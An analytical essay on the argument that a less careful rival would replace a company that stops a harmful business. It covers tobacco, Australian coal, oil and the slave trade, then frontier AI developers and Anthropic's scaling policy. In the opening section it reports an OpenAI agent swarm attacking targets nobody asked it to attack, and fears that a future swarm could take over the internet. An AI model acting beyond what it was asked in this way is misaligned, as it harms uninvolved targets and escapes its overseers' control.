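# The argument that a less careful actor would fill the gap, from tobacco and oil to frontier AI

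## What the argument claims and what would have to be true

The cigarette company Philip Morris International (PMI) rejected a public call to stop selling cigarettes, writing in its *Open Response to Letter of 14 September 2017* (2017) that competitors would quickly supply its customers and people would still smoke. The oil company Shell, under pressure from a Dutch court to cut emissions faster, wrote in *Climate litigation and activism* that if it stopped selling petrol, drivers would buy just as much from other companies. Anthropic, which develops some of the world's most capable AI systems, wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused for safety while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe.

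All three companies made a form of the replacement argument, which is that stopping a harmful activity would do no good, or would do harm, because another and perhaps less careful actor would take it up. Critics of Australia's coal exports call this argument the "drug dealer's defence", according to an economic analysis in The Conversation.

### The weak version and the strong version

The weak version of the argument, which PMI and Shell made, is that stopping makes no difference because someone else will do the same thing. The strong version is that stopping makes matters worse because the replacement is less careful. Anthropic's statement is an example of the strong version, as is one by the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese. The Conversation quotes him as saying that other countries would replace Australian coal with dirtier fuel and global emissions would rise.

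If the weak version is true, a company has one less reason to stop, but no reason to continue beyond those it already had, such as profit. The strong version, if true, gives the company a new reason to continue, which some people would call a duty. The strong version also takes more evidence to establish.

Companies often add a claim between these two, that the harmful business pays for something good. PMI pointed to its smoke-free products, Shell to its work helping customers cut emissions, and Anthropic to its safety research. The claim has some merit. The journalist Marc Gunther observes in *Can Big Tobacco redeem itself?* that the Marlboro brand generates the cash behind PMI's move away from cigarettes. But it is a separate claim and needs its own evidence that the good work is worth the harm and could not continue without the harmful business.

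### Stigma, and why AI companies make the argument too

The argument comes up often in disreputable industries because campaigns that stigmatize an industry push out the owners who care most about their reputation, and the buyers tend to care less. Fortune (2021) reported that sales of oil assets can lead to higher emissions under new operators. Stigma can also make replacement harder, since, according to The Conversation, most of the world's banks and insurers now refuse to finance or insure new coal.

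Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of their leaders describe the work as dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, lists risks that include losing control of AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He gives two reasons for thinking the danger has become more pressing. First, AI does a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Second, in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that act on their own over many steps, carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over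 the entire internet.

Many researchers outside the companies share the general concern. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

Cigarettes kill a predictable number of people each year, whereas the worst harm from AI might not happen, and AI leaders also expect the technology to cure diseases. A "less careful" AI developer is therefore one that runs a higher risk of catastrophe, and that risk is much harder to measure than tar or carbon dioxide.

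### Five premises

For the strong version to hold, and to serve as a defence of carrying on, five things have to be true:

1. A replacement exists and is able to do the work.
2. It would act on nearly the same scale and at nearly the same time.
3. It would do more harm than the actor who stopped.
4. The actor's own presence does not create the replacement, speed it up or embolden it.
5. No rule or agreement could bind both of them.

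The weak version needs all of these except the premise about greater harm.

**An able replacement** is easiest to find in street drug dealing. According to The Conversation, the job takes little skill and pays above the minimum wage, so a new dealer turns up as soon as the police arrest the old one. Cigarettes look similar. PMI put its share of the world market at about 15%, so rivals with their own factories and brands already sell the rest. Frontier AI has far fewer candidates, and Anthropic allows that the premise can fail. If Anthropic has or will soon have a very powerful model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company's policy is to delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Spare capacity at a rival, or a rival model that performs about as well, would support the premise, while a long period in which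 nobody else could offer the product would count against it.

Whether others fill the gap depends largely on how a company stops. If it sells its plant, it supplies the replacement itself. Gunther says PMI could in theory sell its cigarette business, but any buyer would continue it. If a company closes its plant instead, rivals have to find the capacity to replace its output.

On **scale and timing**, the useful quantity is the replacement rate, the share of the withdrawn activity that others make up, from 0 for none to 1 for all. (Economists of fossil fuels call it leakage.) The Conversation explains why the rate for coal should be below 1. Mines have different costs, so if a cheap producer withdraws, the mine that replaces it probably needs a higher price to break even. Buyers use less coal at that higher price, so total use falls even though rivals sell more. Partial replacement can still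 make stopping harmful if the replacement is bad enough. A rival that does twice the harm per unit cancels the benefit once it makes up half of the lost output.

Delay matters as well as quantity, and in AI it may matter more. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) defends staying in the race when a global pause is out of reach, and takes leads of two or six months seriously as time for safety research. By that standard, leaving gains something even if a rival fills the whole gap six months later. The premise survives if total sales, total emissions or the dates of new frontier models hardly change after someone leaves. It fails if prices rise and consumption falls, or if the frontier advances more slowly.

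The premise of **greater harm** concerns the harm ratio, which is the replacement's harm per unit of activity divided by that of the actor who withdrew. The strong version of the argument needs a ratio above 1. The replacement is whoever would actually pick up the work, which may not be the worst firm in the industry. If a careful AI developer closed and its customers and staff moved to the next most careful one, the ratio might be close to 1 even if another company in the field were reckless.

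Companies' opinions of themselves are poor evidence. Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, reports that each American developer claims to be the only one that would deploy the most powerful AI morally. At most one of them can be right. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, says the crude nationalist case for racing ahead and the thoughtful one both rest on the same belief, "we are the good guys", which people on both sides of a conflict commonly hold. Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. If Benton is right, the ratio between the leading firms is closer to 1 than their public statements suggest. Measured differences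 would be better evidence, such as emissions per barrel before and after a sale, or one developer's safeguards holding up under outside testing where another's fail.

People who use the argument tend to treat the replacement as fixed, when **their own conduct** may have helped to produce it. In its letter, PMI assumes a fixed number of people who want to smoke. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, in *If Philip Morris Is Serious About a…*, describes flavoured cigarettes that appeal to young people and aggressive marketing near elementary schools. To the extent that such marketing works, the company created some of the demand that rivals would "step in" to meet.

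In AI the effect could run in either direction. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". But a leading company may also draw its rivals towards safer practices by example and competition, which Anthropic calls a race to the top. To encourage this, Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. There is some evidence for this effect. Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own first framework in 2023, though adopting a framework demands much less of a company than slowing down. The premise would be weaker if rivals hurried a release or raised their spending after each of the speaker's launches, and stronger if they kept to the same schedules whatever the speaker did.

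The first four premises concern what would happen if one actor stopped alone. The last premise, that **no rule or agreement could bind both**, is needed to conclude that the actor should carry on, because if a rule could stop everyone, the actor would have choices besides carrying on and stopping alone. For tobacco and oil, this premise looks doubtful. A national law can bind every lawful seller in a country, even if smugglers and foreign producers escape it, and Shell itself wrote that it is for governments to change how society uses energy.

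The premise is disputed for AI. In February 2026 Anthropic cited slow government action and an anti-regulatory political climate among its reasons for no longer promising the strictest safeguards on its own. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund replied in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic's own logic requires it to push harder for regulation. By the autumn Amodei was doing more of that, proposing coordination among companies in democratic countries, then with authoritarian governments, and later an outline for legislation. Alexander defends racing only as a fallback. In a reply that Ben Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he names a mutual pause that includes governments as his first choice and a pause among the most safety-minded companies as his second. Bengio rejects the companies' case for racing but doubts that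 enough regulation will come in time. He recalls that an American offer in 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control came to nothing within a year. A rival's refusal of an offer that both sides could verify would support the premise, while a binding law, or rivals who asked for the same rule and then kept to it, would defeat it.

### Why the claim is hard to check

The argument depends on comparing two outcomes, one in which a company stays and one in which it leaves and its rivals respond, but only one of them can be observed. Anthropic fears a situation in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones set the pace, but says this "has not yet arisen". The best substitute for observing both outcomes is a natural experiment, a real event such as a ban or a company's exit that lets researchers compare what happened with and without the event.

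A company could also run the test on purpose. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a frontier developer stop training more capable models and start again if others do not follow. Such a pause would test several of the premises while keeping losses limited. The results might be hard to interpret, however, and Irving accepts that companies seldom act on evidence that ambiguous.

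Until someone runs such a test, much depends on who has the burden of proof. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, puts it on the builders. He argues that anyone helping to make something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. A defender of the strong version could answer that, if its premises are true, stopping would also harm people. That answer is persuasive only once there is evidence for the premises.

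### False claims and self-serving claims

The people best placed to make the argument usually profit when others believe it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow, and that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine.

A replacement claim is false if rivals would not fill the gap and self-serving if the speaker gains when people believe it, but neither implies the other. A street dealer who says that someone else would sell the drugs has a convenient excuse, but according to The Conversation the claim is also correct. A coal exporter has the same excuse, but the economics count against it.

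Alexander argues that AI leaders cannot have invented their warnings to help their companies, since they gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that they sincerely believe in the danger, but it is no evidence of what a rival would do if they stopped. Sincere people can also be wrong in ways that suit them. Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, admits that he played down colleagues' warnings for years through motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved.

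What a company does when one of the premises fails is better evidence of good faith than what it says. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is clearly ahead would require a sacrifice, so keeping it would show that the company means the argument, although Anthropic itself decides whether it is ahead. The tobacco industry's record is a reason to wait and see what a company does. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a Philip Morris vice president said in 1954 that the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it had any thought that its product harmed customers, and in 1997 its chief executive said he would shut production down instantly on evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Twenty years later PMI, by then a separate company, accepted that burning tobacco creates most of the harmful compounds linked to smokers' diseases, and gave the replacement argument as its reason for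 continuing to sell cigarettes.

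## How tobacco, oil and coal companies have used the argument

The argument is much older than the cigarette industry. When the British Parliament debated ending the slave trade in the late eighteenth century, the trade's defenders said that France and other rivals would take over whatever Britain gave up. William Wilberforce, who led the abolition campaign in Parliament, replied in 1789 that if the trade was as wicked and unwise as he had described, Britain could wish nothing worse on France than that it take up the trade. William Pitt, the prime minister, said in 1792 that the trade would never end if every country waited for the others, and that Britain, the country most involved, was also the one whose example others were most likely to follow.

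Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, but traders from other countries carried on. Using the SlaveVoyages database, which holds records of some 36,000 voyages, historians estimate that ships of all nations took about 2.0 million captives from Africa in the last quarter of the eighteenth century, over a third of them under the British flag. In the first quarter of the nineteenth they took about 1.9 million, although legal British participation had ended by 1808. The replacement rate was probably lower than the figure close to 1 that these totals suggest. The Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish traders who expanded were mostly supplying Brazil and Cuba, where planters wanted more labour after the revolution in Haiti ruined the largest sugar colony in the Caribbean. Much of that growth would have happened without the British ban, and the total might have been higher if Britain had stayed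 in the trade.

Britain then tried to stop the foreign slave traders who had replaced its own. The Royal Navy patrolled the West African coast from 1808 and over the next half-century seized about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. British governments pressed or paid Portugal, Spain and others to sign treaties that let the navy search their ships. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian ports to seize slave ships, and Brazil began to enforce its own ban. The Atlantic trade ended in the 1860s, after about sixty years of naval and diplomatic pressure. Its defenders had correctly predicted that others would carry it on, but they wrongly assumed that nobody could change this.

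### Tobacco

Philip Morris International has kept to the weak version of the argument from its 2017 letter. In January 2019 it tweeted that if it stopped selling cigarettes tomorrow, "someone else would take our place". Chapman (2019), in *If we stopped selling cigarettes tomorrow, someone else would take our place*, took the tweet as a sign that the company's claim to have changed was being poorly received. In an open letter the same month, its chief executive, André Calantzopoulos, suggested that people were asking the wrong question and that the right one might be when smokers will stop buying cigarettes.

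The 2017 letter answered a demand that PMI stop selling cigarettes at once, and it doesn't discuss slower exits, such as ending cigarette advertising or phasing out the brands over several years. In the letter, PMI also forecast that at least 40 million of its cigarette customers, about 30%, would have switched to its smoke-free products by 2025, and said that this would take intensive persuasion and huge resources. That forecast fits badly with the claim that people would smoke whatever PMI did. If one company's marketing can move that many people off cigarettes, the number of smokers isn't fixed, and the company's spending on promoting Marlboro matters too.

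British American Tobacco (BAT), a London-based rival, prefers the strong version of the argument, in which smugglers replace the legal industry. In *AGM Statement*, a speech to shareholders, BAT's chairman Broughton (2003) said that governments faced a choice between lawful manufacturers who paid their taxes and "traffickers and criminals". In British American Tobacco's *What would a world with no legal tobacco industry really look like?* (2013), a company spokesman said that without the legal industry "traffickers would fill the vacuum", and that traffickers pay no taxes, sell happily to minors and don't care what is in their products. The company added that illegal cigarettes have been found to contain dead insects and animal excrement.

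Insects in smuggled cigarettes have little to do with why smoking kills. Most of the harmful compounds come from burning the tobacco, and a smuggled cigarette burns like any other, so the harm ratio per cigarette is probably close to 1. BAT has a better case on price and age, since untaxed cigarettes are cheap enough for children to buy with pocket money. But BAT was describing the disappearance of the whole legal industry. That is an argument against prohibition, and it doesn't justify a single company staying in business, because if BAT alone closed, most of its customers would switch to another legal brand.

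BAT used the same argument against taxes and import bans, warning governments that smugglers would benefit. A tax widens the gap between the shop price of a legal pack and what a smuggler pays for one, so the smuggler can undercut the shop and still make a profit. Broughton gave the example of Britain, where tax made up more than £3.60 of the £4.60 price of a pack, while Belgium charged less than half as much. An import ban helps smugglers by removing their legal competitors. BAT wanted governments to narrow the tax differences and lift the trade barriers. Taxes and bans do help smugglers in these ways, but the strength of the warning depends on how well the smuggling produced by a given tax has been measured.

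If BAT's internal documents are a fair guide, the company had also been supplying the illicit trade it warned would take its place. *British American Tobacco and the “insidious impact of illicit trade”*, a study of those documents, concluded that BAT had systematically exploited opportunities to supply the contraband trade throughout Africa. Broughton told shareholders that illicit trade stole BAT's sales and harmed its brands. This was surely true of counterfeits, but less obviously true of BAT's own cigarettes sold through smugglers.

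### BAT in Myanmar

In 1999 BAT acquired 60% of a cigarette factory in Myanmar through a merger. A holding company of the military government owned the other 40%, and human rights campaigners wanted BAT out. Broughton told the 2003 meeting that there were "no plans to exit". He said that the factory's 500 employees would not want the company to go, and that well-run businesses spread good practice in employment and trade. BAT argued that a factory run to its standards did the country more good than its departure would. This is the strong version of the argument, although BAT did not name a worse company that would take its place.

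MacKenzie (2018), in *An example for corporate social responsibility*, compared BAT's public statements with its internal documents and found little to support the company's claim to be doing good. The documents mention a few cheap social projects and no significant investment. BAT said its lowest-paid workers earned about £30 a month with overtime and benefits, but one of its managers later disclosed that the overtime rate was a sixth of the rate used to calculate that sum. These workers actually averaged £16.10. In 2000 Michael Prideaux, BAT's director of corporate affairs, wrote that social reporting could provide "air cover" from criticism "while improvements are being made".

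The British government formally asked BAT to leave in July 2003. In November British American Tobacco (2003) announced that it would sell its share to a Singapore investment company that already held a minority stake. BAT made the sale conditional on the factory staying in business and licensed two of its brands to the new owners. It also passed on their assurance that they aimed to maintain its "high operating standards". If BAT believed that assurance, it had little reason to say that its own presence made the difference.

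Production continued because BAT arranged it. MacKenzie notes that the licences let the company keep profiting from its brands in Myanmar with far less scrutiny. By contrast, BAT took care not to equip potential successors who would counterfeit its brands. Broughton had told shareholders that April that BAT no longer sold its used cigarette-making machines and had destroyed more than 250 of them in a year, to keep them out of the wrong hands.

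Campaigners argued the opposite of the strong version, that BAT's replacement in Burma would do less harm. According to 3BL Media's *BAT says Burma pull-out was ‘not the best way’*, the Burma Campaign UK expected the military government to earn less from the factory because the buyer did not appear to be a tobacco firm and would be less efficient than BAT. The campaigners had no figures to support this prediction, but their reasoning is sound. If running a business well is what causes the harm, a competent owner will cause more of it than an incompetent one. BAT returned to Myanmar in 2013 and, according to British American Tobacco (2023), ceased operations there again in October 2021.

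### Coal and oil

Australian leaders from both main parties have defended coal exports this way, often moving from the weak version of the argument to the strong one. In late October 2015 a journalist asked the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, about a moratorium on coal. He replied that it would make "not the blindest bit of difference to global emissions", because Australia's customers would buy elsewhere (Turnbull 2015, *Announcement of appointment of Dr Alan Finkel AO as next Chief Scientist*). Moments later he said that stopping exports would "arguably" raise emissions, because Australian coal is mostly cleaner than other countries'.

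Anthony Albanese's argument changed in the same way over a few weeks. In December 2019, as opposition leader, he told reporters that if Australia stopped exporting, the coal "would come from a different place" (The New Daily, 2019). By January 2020 he was saying that the replacement coal would produce higher emissions. InDaily's *Cutting coal exports won’t help environment* (2020) reported his words alongside those of Peter Dutton, a government minister, who also said emissions would rise and added that the economy would lose $70 billion. That December Scott Morrison, then prime minister, said other countries' coal had emissions 50% higher than Australia's.

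That number is wrong. AAP FactCheck's *Does foreign coal produce 50 per cent more emissions than Australia’s?* compared the grades of coal that power stations burn. Australia exports bituminous coal, while Indonesia, its main competitor, mostly sells a lower grade called sub-bituminous. Guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put emissions at 94,600 kg of greenhouse gas per terajoule of energy for the Australian type and 96,100 kg for the Indonesian type, a difference of 1.6%. Even lignite, the dirtiest grade, emits only 6.8% more than the Australian type. Indonesian coal contains less energy per tonne, but a power station burning it emits nearly the same amount to produce the same heat.

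The size of the gap matters because stopping raises total emissions only if the replacement rate multiplied by the harm ratio is more than 1. With Morrison's ratio of 1.5, rivals would need to replace just over two-thirds of the lost coal. With a ratio of 1.016, they would need to replace more than 98% of it, or about 94% if every replacement tonne were lignite. These figures cover only burning, not mining or transport. But they imply that the strong version of the coal argument depends on almost total replacement, which the economics of mines with different costs gives reason to doubt.

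As prime minister, Albanese repeated in a July 2022 television interview that replacement coal was likely to produce higher emissions "because of the quality of our product". The interviewer, Sarah Ferguson, said that by the IPCC's figures the difference was not much more than 1%. He answered, "There would be a replacement," which is the weak version of the argument. As proof, he cited China, which had stopped importing Australian coal without burning less coal overall. But China's ban was a buyer's boycott, and Australia kept mining and could sell to someone else, so the episode is little evidence of what would happen if Australia supplied less.

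Defenders of Canadian oil have applied the strong version of the argument to a different harm. In *Ethical Oil* (2010), the Canadian commentator Ezra Levant argued that buyers should prefer oil from Canada's tar sands to oil from countries such as Saudi Arabia because of how those countries treat their people. Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, took up the phrase "ethical oil" in 2011. Norwegian politicians and oil companies point to carbon, because Norway's offshore fields emit less per barrel produced than the world average. But most of a barrel's emissions come from burning the oil, so Norway's advantage applies only to the smaller share that comes from production. A producer that can choose which harm to compare will usually find one on which its rivals are worse. Canada, for example, does well on human rights but badly on carbon, because extracting oil from tar sands takes a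 lot of energy.

### Would they accept a rule that bound their rivals?

A company that keeps operating only because worse rivals would replace it should welcome a rule that stops both it and its rivals. Tobacco, oil and coal companies have mostly not welcomed such rules, though there are some exceptions in tobacco.

The biggest test for tobacco was the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty that governments adopted in 2003. It commits them to use taxes, advertising bans and health warnings against smoking, whichever company makes the cigarettes. During the negotiations, Philip Morris, British American Tobacco (BAT) and Japan Tobacco drew up a joint voluntary code on marketing. In *Project Cerberus* (2008), Hadii Mamudu, Ross Hammond and Stanton Glantz traced the plan through internal documents and concluded that the companies meant it as an alternative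 to the treaty. BAT said it objected to the treaty because national governments should set their own tobacco rules. In its *Statement in response to “BAT in its own words”*, a reply to campaigners, BAT guessed that they saw its success with voluntary responsibility as a threat to "their case for a mandatory approach". But a voluntary code does not restrain a careless rival, which can decline to sign it.

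A company also benefited from being known as the responsible one. Fooks, Gilmore and colleagues (2011), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Access to Policy Élites*, found from industry documents that social responsibility policies can win a tobacco company access to policymakers at the highest level. In 2017 Reuters reported, from internal PMI documents, that the company was still working to weaken the treaty, partly by encouraging governments to send finance and trade officials to treaty meetings instead of health officials. PMI replied that talking to governments is a normal part of business in a regulated industry.

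BAT could fairly object that a treaty restrains lawful companies but not smugglers. Governments addressed that in 2012 with a protocol against illicit trade, which requires them to track cigarette packs from the factory onwards. The large companies said they supported the fight against smuggling, and they promoted a tracking system that PMI had developed and shared with its three main rivals, which they said governments could use straight away. Public health researchers saw this as an attempt by the industry to run the system meant to police it, and the protocol forbids governments to delegate tracking to tobacco companies.

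A more recent case is harder to judge. Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act permanently bans selling tobacco to anyone born in 2009 or later, and it applies to every lawful seller. Philip Morris Limited's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill* (2025), a submission to Parliament from PMI's British affiliate, said that cigarette sales could end within 10 to 15 years in many countries and that the company was "not opposed" to further restrictions on products that burn tobacco. That is more than BAT offered in 2003. But the company wanted the ban to exclude heated tobacco, on which PMI has staked much of its future. It argued that treating heated tobacco like cigarettes would mislead smokers about the risks and keep some of them smoking. It cited Japan, where the smoking rate fell by 5.2 percentage points between 2016 and 2019, as heated tobacco spread, compared with one point in the previous three years.

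That argument is serious when applied to adults who already smoke, but much weaker for the people the ban covers, who will never be able to buy cigarettes legally either. The Examination reported that the government's lawyers made this point after the affiliate threatened to sue in 2023, arguing that once the ban is in force, heated tobacco should be compared with no tobacco at all. Philip Morris said that its complaint had been about flaws in the consultation and that it dropped the claim once the government corrected them, according to Asian Trader's *Philip Morris threaten legal action over inclusion of heated tobacco*.

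Other companies and their allies fought the ban more broadly. The University of Bath's *Big Tobacco using same old tactics to react to threat of regulation* reports that researchers analysed 43 industry submissions and found the familiar warning that regulation would feed the black market, along with claims that the ban would lead to violence against shopkeepers. ASH's *Does the Smokefree Generation Really Break EU Law?* (2025) reports that the manufacturers' association was still arguing in December 2025 that the ban broke European Union law that applies in Northern Ireland. The bill became law in April 2026.

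A market leader's support for a binding rule doesn't prove good faith, because the rule may favor the leader. Philip Morris backed the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over American cigarettes. Its smaller rivals opposed the law, saying that its limits on advertising and new products would protect Marlboro's lead.

Oil companies failed the test more plainly over the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. It set binding limits only for rich countries, and an American advertising campaign backed by the oil, coal and car industries attacked it with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work." That was a reasonable complaint about leakage, and the obvious remedy was to include China and India. Yet in October 1997 Lee Raymond, the head of Exxon, told an oil congress in Beijing that developing countries needed to use more fossil fuel, and asked Asian governments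 to help the industry resist policies that could strangle growth. He said that the climate science was uncertain and that poverty was more urgent. Those are reasons to oppose any limit, including one that covered every competitor.

In 2015, the president of Kiribati, a low-lying Pacific nation, called for a global moratorium on new coal mines. *Aussie Gov’t under attack for saying there is ‘moral case’* reported that sixty-one prominent Australians asked world leaders to take up the idea at the Paris climate summit. Turnbull said the moratorium would make no difference because others would sell coal if Australia stopped. His reply treated a call for everyone to stop building mines as a call for Australia alone to stop exporting. NSW Mining, the state's mining lobby, welcomed his answer in *Mainstream political leaders acknowledge advantages of Australian coal exports for global energy* (2015)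 and repeated the claim that Australian coal is cleaner and better suited to tackling poverty.

Turnbull did support some common rules. Five weeks later, in Paris, he backed a global agreement to cut emissions and keep warming below two degrees (Turnbull, 2015, *Press conference with Minister for the Environment*). He was willing to limit how much coal countries burn, but not how much they mine. That position is consistent if the limits on burning are strict enough, because coal exports would then lose their buyers. But the Paris agreement lets each country set its own target, and Australia went on approving new coal mines.

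## How frontier AI companies use the argument

AI companies have used the replacement argument from the start, whereas tobacco, oil and coal companies took it up to defend businesses they already had. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all justified starting another AI developer by pointing to the danger of leaving the field to the existing ones.

### Each new company as the safer alternative

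In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman suggested a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the whole world, and said it would obviously support all regulation. He and Musk announced OpenAI that December. The emails became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

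Within two years of starting OpenAI, its founders were using the argument against each other. In September 2017, Musk wanted control of a planned for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, reminded him that they both feared a dictatorship by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, so it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator.

OpenAI's 2018 charter said that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. This follows from the argument, since a company that stays in the race only to keep out careless rivals has no reason to race a careful one, but users of the argument seldom draw that conclusion. OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival qualifies, and in 2026 it was still competing with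 all its rivals.

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said that a major reason for its existence was that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models, which requires an organization that can build them and also put safety first. This is a version of the claim that a dangerous business pays for something good. Anthropic made the replacement argument directly in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. It wrote that if "powerful AI is coming regardless," it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. It added that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably be proceeding with more caution and less commercial pressure.

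In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in the same month he registered a new AI company, xAI. In April he told the television host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was training its AI to lie and that Google's co-founder Larry Page had not taken safety seriously. Musk said he would offer a third option, an AI that sought the truth and would therefore find humans too interesting to wipe out. A year later Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to shield its work from short-term commercial pressure.

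This history supports one premise of the argument, since every founder expected the existing developers to carry on, and they did. It is much weaker evidence that those developers were more dangerous, because the people who accused them were about to compete with them.

The history also counts against another premise, that a company's own presence does not speed up its rivals. OpenAI's founders meant it as a counterweight to Google. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", according to The New York Times, and within months Google had released a rival chatbot and merged its two main AI laboratories. Google already had similar language models, so OpenAI probably didn't create the capability, but it hurried Google into releasing products and showed investors how much money there was to make.

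A sceptic could say that these founders wanted to run AI companies and found a respectable reason. We can't tell from the fact that they started companies, because sincere and insincere founders would both have done so. But someone who believed the argument and wanted nothing else would first consider joining the most careful existing developer, since each new company adds a competitor and divides the researchers who care about safety. Musk and Sutskever started new companies, but Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very powerful AI, did this in 2024 when he resigned over OpenAI's priorities and moved to Anthropic.

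### How the argument entered company policy

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop under certain conditions. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

Even then, the promise had exceptions that depended on what rivals did. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the October 2024 version contained a much broader exception. If any other frontier developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would be adding little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge how high the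 overall risk was and press the American government to regulate. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones, though readers could easily get the impression that the commitments were binding.

In February 2026, version 3.0 made the exception the general rule. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps this division. It took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December 2026. The company's reason is still that one careful developer's pause could leave the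 world "less safe". It concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

So Anthropic gave up a promise because of a situation it expected but had not yet seen. It could have kept the promise and used the 2024 exception if a careless rival appeared. Williams and Freund offer the best defence of acting earlier. They argue that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep, but they also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

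### The promise to delay when in the lead

In place of the old promise, Anthropic listed three commitments that depend on competitors. They appear in Appendix A of the policy:

- **Anthropic in the lead.** The promise to delay applies if Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model and clearly no competitor soon will. It lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or stops believing that it has a significant lead.
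- **Competitors with strong safety measures.** If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, and delay until it can.
- **General upleveling.** If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

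The first commitment is consistent with the replacement argument. While no rival is close, a delay can't let a careless developer take the lead, so the argument no longer justifies hurrying. The commitment also limits how much Anthropic gives up, since it may resume as soon as a rival catches up.

Whether it ever applies depends partly on what "highly capable" means. Anthropic uses the term for a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses that threshold if AI can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at twice its normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms together produce a ninefold gain in a normal year. At double the rate, a year would bring two ninefold gains, or 81-fold in total.

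Anthropic may already have met this half of the condition. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November the company told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not cross it. The evaluator METR had examined Anthropic's confidential data on its earlier models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by mid-July. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress was running at 1.97 times the normal rate, just short of double, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

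The other half of the condition is much harder to meet. Anthropic needs clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it can't see inside its competitors' laboratories. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". The commitment does not apply when Anthropic is unsure whether it leads. In a close race it will nearly always be unsure, so the commitment would bind mainly in a situation that seems unlikely to occur.

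The second commitment is fragile for a similar reason. It applies only if every relevant competitor can make a strong case for safety, so one careless competitor releases Anthropic from it. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it doesn't promise to.

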